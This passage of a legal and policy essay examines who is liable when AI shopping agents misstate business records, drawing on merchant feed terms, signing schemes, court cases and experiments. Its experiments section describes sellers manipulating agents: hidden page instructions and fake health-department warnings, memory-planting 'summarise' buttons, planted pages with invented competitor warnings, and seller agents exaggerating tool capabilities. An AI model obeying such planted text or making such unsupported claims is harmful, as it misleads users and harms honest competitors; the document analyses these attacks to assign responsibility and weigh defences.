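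The agent told the customer only what was in the record, but left out the condition that mattered. An agent using OpenAI's feed would be even more likely to make this omission. The feed's return fields show whether the shop accepts returns, how many days the customer has, and where to find the full policy. They have no place for "unused goods only", so the agent finds that condition only if it opens the link. The feed also doesn't specify when the return period starts, which OpenAI leaves to the linked policy.

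A shop can also contradict itself. If it has entered a return policy in Search Console, Google's tool for website owners, Google ignores the policy in the site's markup. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30 in Search Console but forgets to change the markup. Google then uses 30 days, while an agent that reads the page's code uses 60, and both figures come from the shop.

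### Errors that a record prevents

A feed is most useful for prices, because a shop can send a new price within minutes of changing it instead of waiting for an AI service to replace its old copy of a page. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* still warns of some delay before a change appears. The shop also has to remember to send the regular price when a sale ends, because the feed doesn't act on the sale's end date. Otherwise, ChatGPT may keep showing the sale price until the shop updates it.

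Stable identifiers prevent many cases of mistaken identity. A GTIN, the number under a product's barcode, identifies a specific item, and a set of three notebooks would normally have a different number from a single one. An agent that compared the two numbers before ordering would have caught the mismatch in the Buy for Me example. Businesses have identifiers too, such as the VAT number in the sample record, and company numbers distinguish Caterers A and B despite their nearly identical names.

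The number helps caterer A only if the inspectors' register contains it too. If the register lists firms only by name, the agent has to match names again, however carefully caterer A filled in its profile. Public bodies could therefore prevent many mix-ups by adding company numbers to the records they publish, and caterer A would not have to do anything.

Other errors remain. A record can be true but selective, for example if a caterer publishes its excellent hygiene rating from 2024 and leaves out the poor one from 2026. It can also contain claims that nobody has checked. OpenAI does not verify reviews and ratings, and the labels that ChatGPT puts on products, such as "Most popular", are its own unverified output. A record also does little to counter an accusation the business has never heard of. OpenAI's feed has fields for price, stock and returns, but none in which caterer A could report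 that inspectors have never closed its kitchen.

A record can also be false by accident. One of Google's own examples sets a 30-day return limit for a holiday period that begins on 1 December 2025 and ends on 5 January 2025. The end date comes before the start date, so software that took the dates literally would never apply the limit. Google warns that its testing tool can't find problems beyond syntax. Shop software also introduces mistakes. If a merchant leaves the seller's name blank, Intershop's software fills in "Demo Shop", and if there is no link to a return policy, it inserts the shop's own address.

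### Signed does not mean true

Some of these formats support digital signatures, which show who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since. The business signs with a private key that only it holds and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. To sign an Agent Card, software first puts the contents into a fixed order, so that the same facts always produce the same text. It then computes the signature from that text, and the check fails if anyone later changes even one character.

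Signing a card protects a business against tampering. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack in which somebody copies a trusted card and changes only the address to which other agents send their requests. The original signature would no longer match the copy, but an agent has to check the signature to detect this. *Card Signing*, by the agent software maker AG2, notes that both signing and checking are optional.

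Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) promises too much when it advertises signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". As Ghumare explains, a signature protects the card's integrity, but the agent must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. An impostor can sign a forged card with its own key, and the signature will be valid. UCP partly solves this by tying the names of a company's own functions to its web domain, which agents have to check. But anybody can register a domain that resembles caterer A's.

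A signed statement can be false even when the signature certainly comes from the right firm. Caterer B could sign a profile falsely claiming that inspectors had never closed its kitchen. The signature would still be useful in court, because caterer B could hardly deny having made the claim.

Evidence that a claim is true has to come from someone other than the business. The World Wide Web Consortium, which maintains web standards, has a format for this called Verifiable Credentials. The inspectorate would sign a statement that the firm with caterer A's company number passed its inspection on a certain date. Caterer A would add the statement to its profile, and an agent would check it with the inspectorate's public key. The agent would also have to check whether the inspectorate had since withdrawn the statement, because a business has an incentive to keep showing a favorable one.

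Other schemes verify less. The company code in Google's full sample record is a Legal Entity Identifier, which an issuing organisation checks against official business registers. It confirms that the firm exists but doesn't cover matters such as kitchen hygiene. Google sometimes asks for outside proof. According to Google's *Misrepresentation*, a shop suspended for posing as a brand's partner can support its appeal with a contract or a public statement from the brand.

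### What merchants promise the platforms

Platforms rarely check merchants' records in advance and instead make merchants promise that the records are accurate. Under OpenAI's Merchant Feed Terms of Service, published in June (OpenAI, 2026), the merchant warrants that its information "is and will remain complete, correct and current". A record that is true but selective arguably breaches the promise that the information is "complete". If OpenAI asks, the merchant must also help resolve any differences between its feed and its website.

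Google's *Shopify Merchant Addendum*, which covers Shopify merchants who sell through a checkout inside Google's products, similarly makes the merchant responsible for item information, including price and availability, and disclaims responsibility for "any issues related to an order". Google can also suspend a merchant's account without warning for misrepresentation, which includes using a false business name, having an unclear return policy or refusing a return that the policy allows. In deciding, it may consider third-party sources as well as the merchant's own data.

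OpenAI tells buyers to confirm the final price, availability and return policy with the merchant before they buy. The merchant guarantees the information it supplies, but OpenAI, whose model turns that information into an answer, doesn't promise either party that the answer is accurate. The buyer can't enforce the merchant's guarantee, because the feed terms exclude rights for third parties.

A shop that submits a feed also gives up some of its own legal protection. OpenAI caps its total liability to the shop at $1,000, and an arbitrator in San Francisco decides any dispute. The shop waives injunctions over several matters, including any demand that OpenAI modify its service. A broad reading of that waiver would rule out the kind of order the Munich publishers won against Google. A narrower reading, limited to the use of the feed, seems fairer. Shop owners who submit a feed so that ChatGPT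 shows the right price are unlikely to have considered either reading.

### When the record is wrong

Suppose the stationery shop accepts returns for 30 days, but its record lists 60. The agent reports 60, and the shop rejects a return on day 45. The shop should bear the loss because it misstated its own terms to its customer, as Air Canada did. It can't object that the customer never saw the record, because it published the record for agents to pass on. In Europe and Britain, the false figure may also be a misleading commercial practice.

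The operator acted reasonably in relying on the record. A shop knows its own return policy best, and it has a reason to state the policy correctly because a promise of free returns for 60 days costs it money if customers hold it to its word. An agent has much less justification for repeating as fact a shop's claim to be the city's favourite stationer, since the shop commits itself to nothing by making that claim.

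An operator can't reasonably rely on a record that is visibly wrong. A seller called "Demo Shop" or a holiday period that ends before it begins should raise doubt, and a simple automated check would find both. The same applies once a customer has reported that the shop really allows only 30 days.

Often the shop's software supplier made the mistake. The customer can't know this, and the shop chose the supplier, so the shop should answer to the customer and then try to recover the money from the supplier. OpenAI's terms likewise make a merchant responsible for anyone who submits the feed on its behalf. This responsibility is harder on shops whose software publishes records by default, since their owners may not know that a record exists. Shopify and similar companies could help by showing owners what agents will read about them.

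### When the agent misstates a correct record

Suppose the record correctly gives 60 days, but the agent tells the customer that the shop accepts no returns, so the customer buys elsewhere. The Munich court expected Google to compare its text with the linked pages. That comparison is much easier here, because the operator only has to check its agent's sentence against one number and one category, rather than interpret a law firm's article. A clear record should therefore make it harder for an operator to argue that it took reasonable care.

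Sometimes the platform's own rules create the error. Merchants can leave the field for a product's condition blank, but OpenAI may then treat the product as new. If a second-hand bookshop skips the field, ChatGPT could offer its worn paperbacks as new. The bookshop shares the blame, because OpenAI instructs merchants to specify used goods. But ChatGPT may also shorten merchants' titles and descriptions, and a merchant has done nothing wrong if ChatGPT shortens "refurbished phone, no charger" to "phone".

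OpenAI's terms might nevertheless make the merchant pay. The merchant must indemnify OpenAI, meaning cover the cost of other people's claims, whenever a claim is "arising out of or related to Merchant Content". A buyer's complaint about the missing charger is related to that content. Taken literally, the clause would make a shop pay for ChatGPT's distortion of the shop's correct description. An arbitrator might well refuse to apply it that way, because California law governs the contract and Californian courts have traditionally been reluctant to apply a general indemnity to the protected company's own active negligence. OpenAI could remove the doubt by excluding errors that its model introduces from the indemnity.

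### When other people contradict the record

The record lists free returns for 60 days, but forty reviewers complain that the shop ignores their emails and keeps their money. Both may be accurate, because the record gives the shop's policy, which the shop may not follow. Google's rules count refusing a promised return as misrepresentation. In October 2025, Google's *Clarifying Misrepresentation policy for Shopping ads and free listings* (2025) added return processes that don't work as an example.

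A business is the best source for its prices, opening hours and terms because it sets them. It is a poor source on whether it keeps its promises or runs a clean kitchen, since it gains from a flattering answer. An operator can reasonably rely on a shop's record for the length of the return period. But if its agent adds that returns are easy, despite having access to forty complaints about them, the operator has misled the user.

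The complaints may also be false, since a competitor can write fake reviews as easily as a seller can embellish its own record to influence agents. The agent should report both the policy and the complaints, each with its source. If caterer A's profile shows a clean record but a local newspaper reports a closure, the agent should check the inspectors' register, which is more reliable than either.

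### Is it careless to ignore a record?

Whether an operator is careless to ignore a party's description of itself depends largely on the format. An operator that ignores llms.txt is hardly careless, since the files are often generic and can be wrong. Common Crawl found one that listed its crawler as blocked, although the website's access rules allowed it. Linehan reports that, according to Google's guidance, websites don't need the file to appear in AI search. By contrast, an operator that asks a shop for a feed and makes the shop guarantee every price has no good reason to show a different price taken from an old web page.

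JSON-LD is an intermediate case. An agent that has already downloaded a page could read the JSON-LD block with very little extra work. But human visitors don't see the block, so a mistake in it can go unnoticed for years, and an operator may reasonably prefer the text that customers actually read. In a case like *Walters*, the operator could also point out that its competitors ignore JSON-LD. The operator's best argument for ignoring the block, that the visible text is more reliable, fails if that text gives the same information and the agent still contradicts it.

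Caterer A would also have to show that reading its record would have prevented the loss. A profile with only opening hours and a menu would not have corrected a false report about an inspection, but a profile with a company number might have, if the register also contained that number.

### Businesses and people without a record

Businesses without records are already at a disadvantage, because an agent that can't find a price or a return policy will tend to choose a shop where it can. The law should not also give them less protection against false statements. Courts can reduce a claimant's damages if its own carelessness contributed to the loss, but a caterer that publishes no profile hasn't been careless towards anyone. Many businesses can't submit a feed to OpenAI, which accepts only approved partners. Others may reasonably reject the feed terms to keep their right to go to court.

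There is still a case for a rule that favours businesses with records. A business can often prevent mistakes about itself more easily than anyone else, and the rule would encourage businesses to publish. This argument works for facts that only the business knows. A shop that hides its return policy can't complain if an agent reports that it found none, but the agent should not say that the shop refuses returns. OpenAI's feed rules correctly treat a blank returns field as "unspecified" rather than "no".

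Private individuals seldom have such a record, and the merchant formats don't help them. The Aachen doctor could have published a statement that he had never received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion, but that would have spread the accusation to people who had never heard it. To distinguish himself reliably from others with the same name, he might also have had to publish his date of birth or home address. Some people have good reasons to stay hard to find, such as a woman who has left a violent partner. European data protection law lets individuals demand the correction of false data without publishing anything about themselves. An operator should not be able to excuse a false accusation on the grounds that its victim had no profile.

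## Experiments with sellers who write to influence agents

A business that publishes information for AI agents can word it to influence them. Caterer B, for example, could describe its menu accurately in words that agents respond to, which is honest presentation. It could praise itself and leave out its hygiene record, which is selective praise. It could falsely claim that it won an award or that caterer A has closed. Or it could plant an instruction on its page telling the agent to book caterer B, whatever the customer asked for. Researchers have tried all of these methods on AI agents, and some companies already use them on the public. Depending on the method, the seller may harm the user, an honest competitor or a business it has accused. The operator may share the blame if its agent was too easy to influence.

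### Honest presentation

Even an accurate rewrite of a product description can change what agents buy. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed an AI agent eight real products of one type, such as staplers, and let it buy one. After 200 trials, they had a second AI model use the sales figures to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. Then they repeated the 200 trials.

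The new description made no measurable difference in three quarters of the cases and a large difference in the rest. A phone cover's share of purchases rose by 23.6 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the buyer, and a mousepad's rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1. The average gain overall was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on the buying model. Only one seller rewrote its description in each test, so the gains might shrink if every seller did the same.

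Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such effects in money. Their agents chose between two closely matched headphones or coffee machines, one of which had an extra sentence in its description. The researchers raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. In six test conditions, agents chose the product with the extra sentence at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the sentence was worth anything from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. One of the largest premiums went to a product whose listing said that nine out of ten buyers keep it, when its competitor's listing reported the same fact as one in ten buyers returning it. Most of the models were older, such as GPT-4o.

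A competitor has no legal claim over any of this. Sellers may choose their words, and a competitor who loses sales can improve its own description. But the user may have a complaint against the operator if pleasant wording led the agent to pay a fifth more. OpenAI promises its European consumers reasonable skill and care, and a shopping agent that overpays because of wording arguably fails to meet that standard. The user would still have to prove that the wording decided the purchase, which is hard to do from a single order.

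Agents also have weaknesses that can affect sales even when no seller exploits them on purpose. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors, question the businesses' agents and pay. Every model tested chose the first offer it received in 60 to 100% of cases and hardly ever chose the third. An honest caterer could therefore lose an order to a worse one by replying a few seconds later. Only the operator can fix this, for example by making its agent wait for several offers and compare them.

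### Selective praise

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of identical tools (small programs that a model can call to complete a task) with descriptions that were the same except for text added to one of them. When the added text praised the tool and urged the model to use it, GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B used that tool more than seven times as often as the other. Combining several additions raised the ratio to more than eleven. Naming a famous company as the developer increased GPT-4.1's use of the tool but made almost no difference to Qwen's.

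Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, describes a similar practice among companies in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He cites a study of questions about the best product in a category, in which ChatGPT cited a blog post by a company that ranked itself first among its competitors in about 44% of cases. A user who reads only ChatGPT's answer may take the ranking for an independent judgment, whereas someone who visits the company's website can see who wrote it and discount it.

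American courts call sellers' vague praise of their own products "puffery" and do not treat it as a statement of fact. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone. This rule assumes that such praise does not influence buyers, but it plainly influenced GPT-4.1, so an honest competitor could argue that courts should judge praise by its effect on the agents that read it.

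Courts would have good reason to refuse, because the same sentence would otherwise be lawful or unlawful depending on which model read it, and a seller could not know that in advance. It makes more sense to expect the operator to build an agent that discounts slogans, as any competent human assistant would. If the agent tells the user, as its own finding, that caterer B is the best in the city, the operator has misled the user, even though caterer B only boasted.

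Leaving out a fact can be more serious than boasting. A caterer that publishes only its old, excellent hygiene rating may be misleading consumers under European and British law. The agent's operator shares the blame if the agent could have found the newer, poor rating in a public register.

### False claims

In the Microsoft simulation, some businesses invented official awards or customer reviews, or warned of contaminated food at nearby restaurants. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 largely ignored these claims. GPT-4o and two small open models sent more of their payments to the dishonest businesses.

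The better models' resistance may be weak evidence that they can detect lies, because these claims were loud and crude. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested a less obvious falsehood, a listing that mentioned features the product did not have. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had largely ignored the invented awards, preferred the false listing to an honest one for the same product at least 95% of the time. An agent can recognise an exaggerated style, but it cannot tell from a plausible listing alone that a feature does not exist.

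*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up on recent models. On each of two platforms, ten real data tools competed to answer 360 questions about Amazon products or Instagram accounts. The researchers had run every tool beforehand, so they knew which ones could answer each question. Each tool had a seller agent, which saw a sample of what its tool could return and rewrote the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. It was instructed to get the tool chosen more often, with no mention of honesty or exaggeration. The buyers were agents running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

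All five seller models tested began to claim data that their tools did not reliably deliver. Four exaggerated only mildly, and buyers found answers about as often as before. About half of the claims by the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had no support in the sample it had seen. Its tool descriptions became so similar that buyers mostly took whichever tool came first in the list. Their success on the Amazon questions fell from almost 90% to about 30%, roughly what random choice would achieve. Some of the researchers work at Google, which makes the finding about Google's model more credible.

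The sellers with the best tools lost share even in some markets where buyers were no worse off. The most capable Amazon tool won about 63% of choices with its original description. Its share fell to 11% when Gemini wrote the descriptions. It also fell, to 49%, when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them, even though buyers still got their answers from other good tools. An honest competitor can therefore have a complaint even if no user does.

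The seller is the obvious defendant when its claims about itself are false. A user who pays for a feature the product lacks can demand a refund, and in the European Union a trader may never claim an official approval it does not have. In the United States, a competitor that loses sales can sue under the Lanham Act even if, as in this experiment, nobody told the seller's agent to lie. Under the British guidance on AI agents, a seller could not excuse itself by saying that it had only asked its agent for more sales.

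If caterer B invents a closure at caterer A, caterer A has a much better claim against caterer B than against the operator. Caterer B made the story up and so knew it was false, which is enough fault for both defamation and injurious falsehood. Caterer A would struggle to show that the operator knew. A public web page also reaches human readers, so caterer A can prove publication more easily than if only one user's agent had made the statement. Caterer A's main difficulty is finding out who wrote the page.

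A seller can also keep its own listing true and plant false claims about competitors elsewhere. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) tested a listing with a true but unusual statement that prompts an agent to search the web, where it finds planted pages with invented warnings that make every competing product look dangerous. The researchers simulated the search results and asked models to rank seven beauty products, supplements, jobs or rental homes. The Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the manipulated item higher in most of these categories, while GPT 5.4 and the Grok models mostly did not. When asked directly, most models recognised the warnings as fake, but they almost never pointed out the manipulation while ranking.

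The competitors in this scheme would find it hard to sue for defamation, because the warnings name none of them. Their better argument is that the listing and the planted pages together are false advertising, which under American law includes literally true statements that mislead. Platform rules offer them little help. Davidson and colleagues found that all 15 platforms they examined require sellers to tell the truth about their own products, but none prohibits text designed to steer an agent.

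Early in 2026, Germain published an article on his own website that falsely called him a champion hot-dog eater. He recounts in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that this took 20 minutes and that ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the claim, while Claude did not. Few other pages probably covered competitive eating among technology journalists, so the AI services had almost nothing to compare his article with. A small caterer is in a similar position, because a single false article may be most of what is online about its kitchen. Gizmodo reports that ChatGPT and Google have since stopped repeating the claim, but Germain could draw attention to the error through the BBC.

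### Hidden instructions

A seller can also disguise text on its web page as an instruction to the agent. Bansal and colleagues tested a basic version that told agents to choose a certain restaurant, and a stronger one that imitated an emergency warning and falsely stated that the health department had closed a named competitor. GPT-4o and the two small models often sent all their payments to the business that had planted the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger version.

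Companies already use a milder form. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different texts, from 31 companies, written to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Many websites offer a button for an AI summary of the page. In these cases, the button opened the reader's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stored this, it could favour the company weeks later in an unrelated conversation.

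Every company Microsoft identified was a real business, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures do not show how many assistants changed their recommendations. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some behaviour reported earlier.

The user is the main victim, because an assistant that should serve them favours someone else. Honest competitors lose recommendations and will rarely learn why. False-advertising law is a poor fit for these planted texts, because an instruction to remember a company is neither true nor false. But the button itself is deceptive, because it offers a summary and also changes the assistant's memory. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and European consumer law prohibits traders from concealing a commercial purpose. Both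 rules would apply even if the company deserved the recommendation.

The user did not write the request and may not have read it, although an operator could point out that it came from the user's own account after the user clicked the button. The operator also chose to let links fill in requests and to let its assistant store preferences without asking. It could show the user any new memory that came from a link and ask for confirmation, which would take a few seconds. Microsoft says that it filters known attack patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content and lets users inspect and delete what its assistant Copilot remembers. The option to delete a planted memory helps only users who suspect that it exists.

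### Can the operator say that it was deceived too?

An operator whose agent passes on a seller's lie can argue that the seller deceived the operator too. This is a good argument when the lie is about something only the seller knows, such as a shop's return policy.

The argument is weaker when the lie concerns a competitor. Caterer B gains from a lie about caterer A's kitchen, and anyone can check the inspectors' register. When the seller plants an instruction, the operator has hardly any excuse for failing to take precautions, because its own system followed a stranger's instruction and neither the user nor caterer A could have prevented that.

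Operators also know about the problem. Google's spam rules for websites now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Google describes the change as a clarification of rules it already enforced, which suggests that it knew of the risk earlier. Search Engine Journal notes that Google has not explained how it will enforce the rule against such manipulation, and PPC Land sees a pattern of Google introducing spam rules before it has systems to detect violations at scale. The rule is therefore weak evidence that Google took care, though it helps to show that a manipulative seller did wrong.

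A careless operator cannot shift all the blame to a dishonest seller. According to the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, another person's wrongdoing does not excuse a defendant who was careless in failing to guard against it. For example, a hotel that gives guests rooms without locks cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar.

No known method stops every manipulation, so it is hard to say how much protection a court can reasonably expect. Mark Walters lost to OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Comparative tests could now supply such evidence. A business that lost sales to planted warnings could show that GPT 5.4 mostly ignored them while Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. But a model that does well in one test may fail another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every tactic in the Microsoft simulation, yet newer Claude models were among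 the most susceptible to the planted warnings. A claimant would therefore need a test of the trick that harmed it, on models available at the time.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) tested agents on shop pages that changed the price or added items to the basket. GPT-5.1 went on to the checkout despite abnormal prices, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet often missed both changes. Ordinary software could catch these tricks by comparing the final basket and total with what the user had approved. An operator that leaves out this check would struggle to claim that it was the seller's victim.

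In some cases, an operator is liable even if someone deceived its AI. The Munich publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault to obtain an injunction, so Google could not have defended itself by showing that someone had tricked its AI. A trader can also mislead consumers without intending to. The seller's lie then matters mainly when the operator tries to recover its money. Merchants who submit a product feed to OpenAI guarantee their data by contract, which gives OpenAI a basis for recovery. OpenAI has no such contract with whoever planted a false web page, and that person may be anonymous or abroad. Caterer A may prefer to sue the operator for the same reason.

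### What the defences cost honest sellers

The easiest defence is to tell seller agents to be honest. In a shorter rerun by Tang and colleagues, adding one sentence that asked the agents to claim only what their tools returned reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's exaggeration to a mild level. But the seller writes the agent's instructions and may earn more by leaving that sentence out.

Tang and colleagues therefore propose that marketplaces publish each tool's results beside the seller's description. This would not disadvantage honest sellers, and it suits software because the marketplace can observe every result. A booking platform can similarly record whether caterer A's food arrived on time, but it cannot observe how the food was prepared.

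Platforms can also punish sellers after complaints, although some complaints are wrong. In one set of simulations in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, a fixed penalty for each complaint left an honest seller with 91% of its normal sales, while a rule that ignored a low level of complaints left it with all of its normal sales. However, the more tolerant rule lets a dishonest seller lie occasionally without being punished. Either rule would need protection against competitors who deliberately file false complaints.

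*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market in which sellers can back their claims with a "truth warrant". If a buyer challenges a claim and the seller lied, the seller pays a penalty instead of keeping the income from the sale. An honest seller pays nothing as long as challenges are decided correctly. In a real market, some challenges against honest sellers would succeed by mistake. A large company can afford those losses, but a caterer with four employees may decide not to offer a warrant, and agents may then trust it less.

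Operators could instead train their agents to distrust anything unfamiliar. Davidson and colleagues tested whether models could tell invented terms from real ones. The models were almost perfect on terms that existed before 2023, but on terms that had appeared since February 2026 they scored between 0.56 and 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An agent that rejected every unfamiliar term would avoid the planted warnings, but it would also reject a small manufacturer's new material.

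An agent that ignored sellers' descriptions would have to rely more on reviews and on badges that platforms award. Allouah and colleagues calculated that, without losing customers, a seller with twice as many reviews could charge 17% to 37% more, depending on the model, and one with a platform's "Overall Pick" badge could charge 65% to 138% more. Established sellers have most of the reviews, so a new caterer with an accurate profile and six reviews could lose to one with six hundred, even if neither had lied. The operator could reduce this disadvantage by having its agent ask the new caterer for its inspection certificate before discounting its profile.

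## Which rule would make operators check: proposals and a worked example

Checking an accusation against its source pages costs an operator money, but most of the loss from a false accusation falls on a business that has no contract with the operator. Whether operators check therefore depends largely on how much checking costs and how much of that loss they are legally liable for.

### How often the answers are wrong

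Google's AI Overviews answered 85% of factual questions correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to a newer version of its Gemini model, according to a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, gives the results for 4,326 searches using questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI wrote to test language models.

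The article concludes that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate is shaky, because it assumes that every search produces an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. Google objects that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. The mistakes probably matter little. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA results on a version that Google corrected. Google's second objection is fair, and SimpleQA results don't show how often an overview falsely accuses a business.

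Oumi also graded only the answer to the question. An overview that gave caterer A's correct founding year but falsely added that it had been closed over hygiene would have counted as correct. A separate measurement covered such additions by testing whether the cited pages supported every claim. Of 1,609 overviews from early 2026, only 39% were both correct and fully supported, and a third of all individual claims lacked support.

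On 158 questions where Oumi could compare the older and newer Gemini versions, the share of answers that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The newspaper presents these figures as shares of the correct answers, but Webb gives them as shares of all 158. An unsupported claim may still be true, since Google may use pages it doesn't cite, but the user can't confirm it from the links.

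Models also differ in how readily they guess. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gives them difficult factual questions in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* benchmark. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it answers wrongly, answers partially or refuses to answer. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A low rate doesn't mean a model knows much, because one that refused every question would score 0%.

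Few developers publish tests specifically for false accusations. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Apertus 1.5, a pair of openly published Swiss models. The testers tried to get the models to confirm a lawsuit that never happened and to write biographies of private people, in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The models almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian, and refused most of the biographies. The developers give no counts. They still decided to release the models, judging them better than other common open ones. The Serbian result suggests that the same model may protect a business in Belgrade less than one in Zurich.

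### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compares a language model to a student sitting an exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and loses nothing if it is wrong. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests therefore get models that guess.

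In a comparison OpenAI published with the paper, the older o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and mostly declined to answer the rest. Ranking the models by correct answers alone puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many false statements.

The researchers propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. When t is 75%, the penalty is three points. A model that is 60% confident would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3), so it scores better by responding "I don't know."

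Some scoring already works this way. On one of its tests, Artificial Analysis deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a refusal, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives correct answers on this test a 10% weight in the firm's overall ranking and a low hallucination rate 5%. A model that knows 60% of the answers would lower its ranking by guessing at all the others, even if many of the guesses were right. When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. A year later, on a harder set of questions, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a scale from −100 to 100.

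Better scoring will not remove every invented statement. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability, cites a proof that a model whose confidence matches its training data must invent answers at a certain minimum rate. That rate is roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the data, and a small caterer's inspection record may well be such a fact. The review concludes that companies and regulators have to manage invented statements rather than wait for them to disappear. But the proof concerns a model that must answer from memory. An agent can check the register or say that it doesn't know, and its operator decides how often it does either.

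### When a check pays

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an agent gives a million answers a year, and 100 of them contain a false accusation, each costing the accused party €5,000. Each error also costs the operator €20 in goodwill, because some users find out and use the service less. An automated check that compares each answer with its sources costs €0.01 per answer and removes 80% of these errors.

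The check costs €10,000 a year and prevents 80 errors. Preventing them would save the described parties €400,000 but the operator only €1,600 (80 × €20), so without liability the operator doesn't check.

If one victim in 20 recovers the full loss, each error costs the operator an average of €250 in damages, plus the €20. The check now saves 80 × €270, or €21,600, so the operator buys it. If only one victim in 50 recovers, average damages fall to €100 per error and the check saves €9,600. That is €400 less than the check costs, so the operator doesn't buy it. The operator breaks even on the check when about one victim in 48 recovers.

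One successful claim in 50 may be optimistic. Most victims never learn of the statement, and few who do will risk more than €5,000 in legal fees to recover €5,000. Legislators can make up for missing claims by raising the award. With one successful claim in 50, an award of €5,250 would make the check worthwhile. With one in 500, the award would have to be €52,500, and some people would then search for errors that had done them no harm. American credit reporting law applies a modest version of this method, awarding fixed damages without proof of loss.

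Making the check cheaper could achieve more than raising the award. Most answers contain no accusation, and software costing €0.001 per answer might be able to pick out those that do. If it could, and the agent gave 1,000 true warnings a year besides the 100 false ones, the operator would need to compare only 1,100 answers with their sources. The bill would fall to €1,011, less than the €1,600 in goodwill that the check saves, so the operator would check even without liability. The software would miss some accusations because they sound harmless, such as "no longer caters for schools".

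The assumption that a check removes 80% of errors is the hardest to defend. Oumi verified its checking software by hand on 25 accurate overviews and, Webb reports, found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. That is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Checking against sources also misses false accusations that appear in the sources themselves.

### True warnings that disappear

An operator can also avoid false accusations by saying nothing bad about anybody. The user who asks about caterer B then never learns that inspectors closed its kitchen.

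Suppose the check wrongly blocks 5% of the 1,000 true warnings, and each missing warning costs a user €1,000, for example because the user hires a builder who takes the deposit and disappears. Users rarely discover that a warning is missing, so the operator loses only €5 in goodwill for each one. One in 20 victims of a false accusation still recovers the full loss.

| Operator's choice | Operator's yearly cost | Loss to described parties before compensation | Loss to users from missing warnings |
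|---|---|---|---|
| No check | €27,000 | €500,000 | €0 |
| Check every answer | €15,650 | €100,000 | €50,000 |
| Withhold every accusation, true or false | €5,000 | €0 | €1,000,000 |

Liability has made checking cheaper for the operator than doing nothing, but withholding negative information is cheaper still. Such silence is also the worst choice for everybody else, since the total loss is twice what it was without a check. If users noticed missing warnings often enough for each to cost the operator €20 in goodwill, the operator would go back to checking. Requiring operators to tell users when they withhold negative information would give them more to lose from silence.

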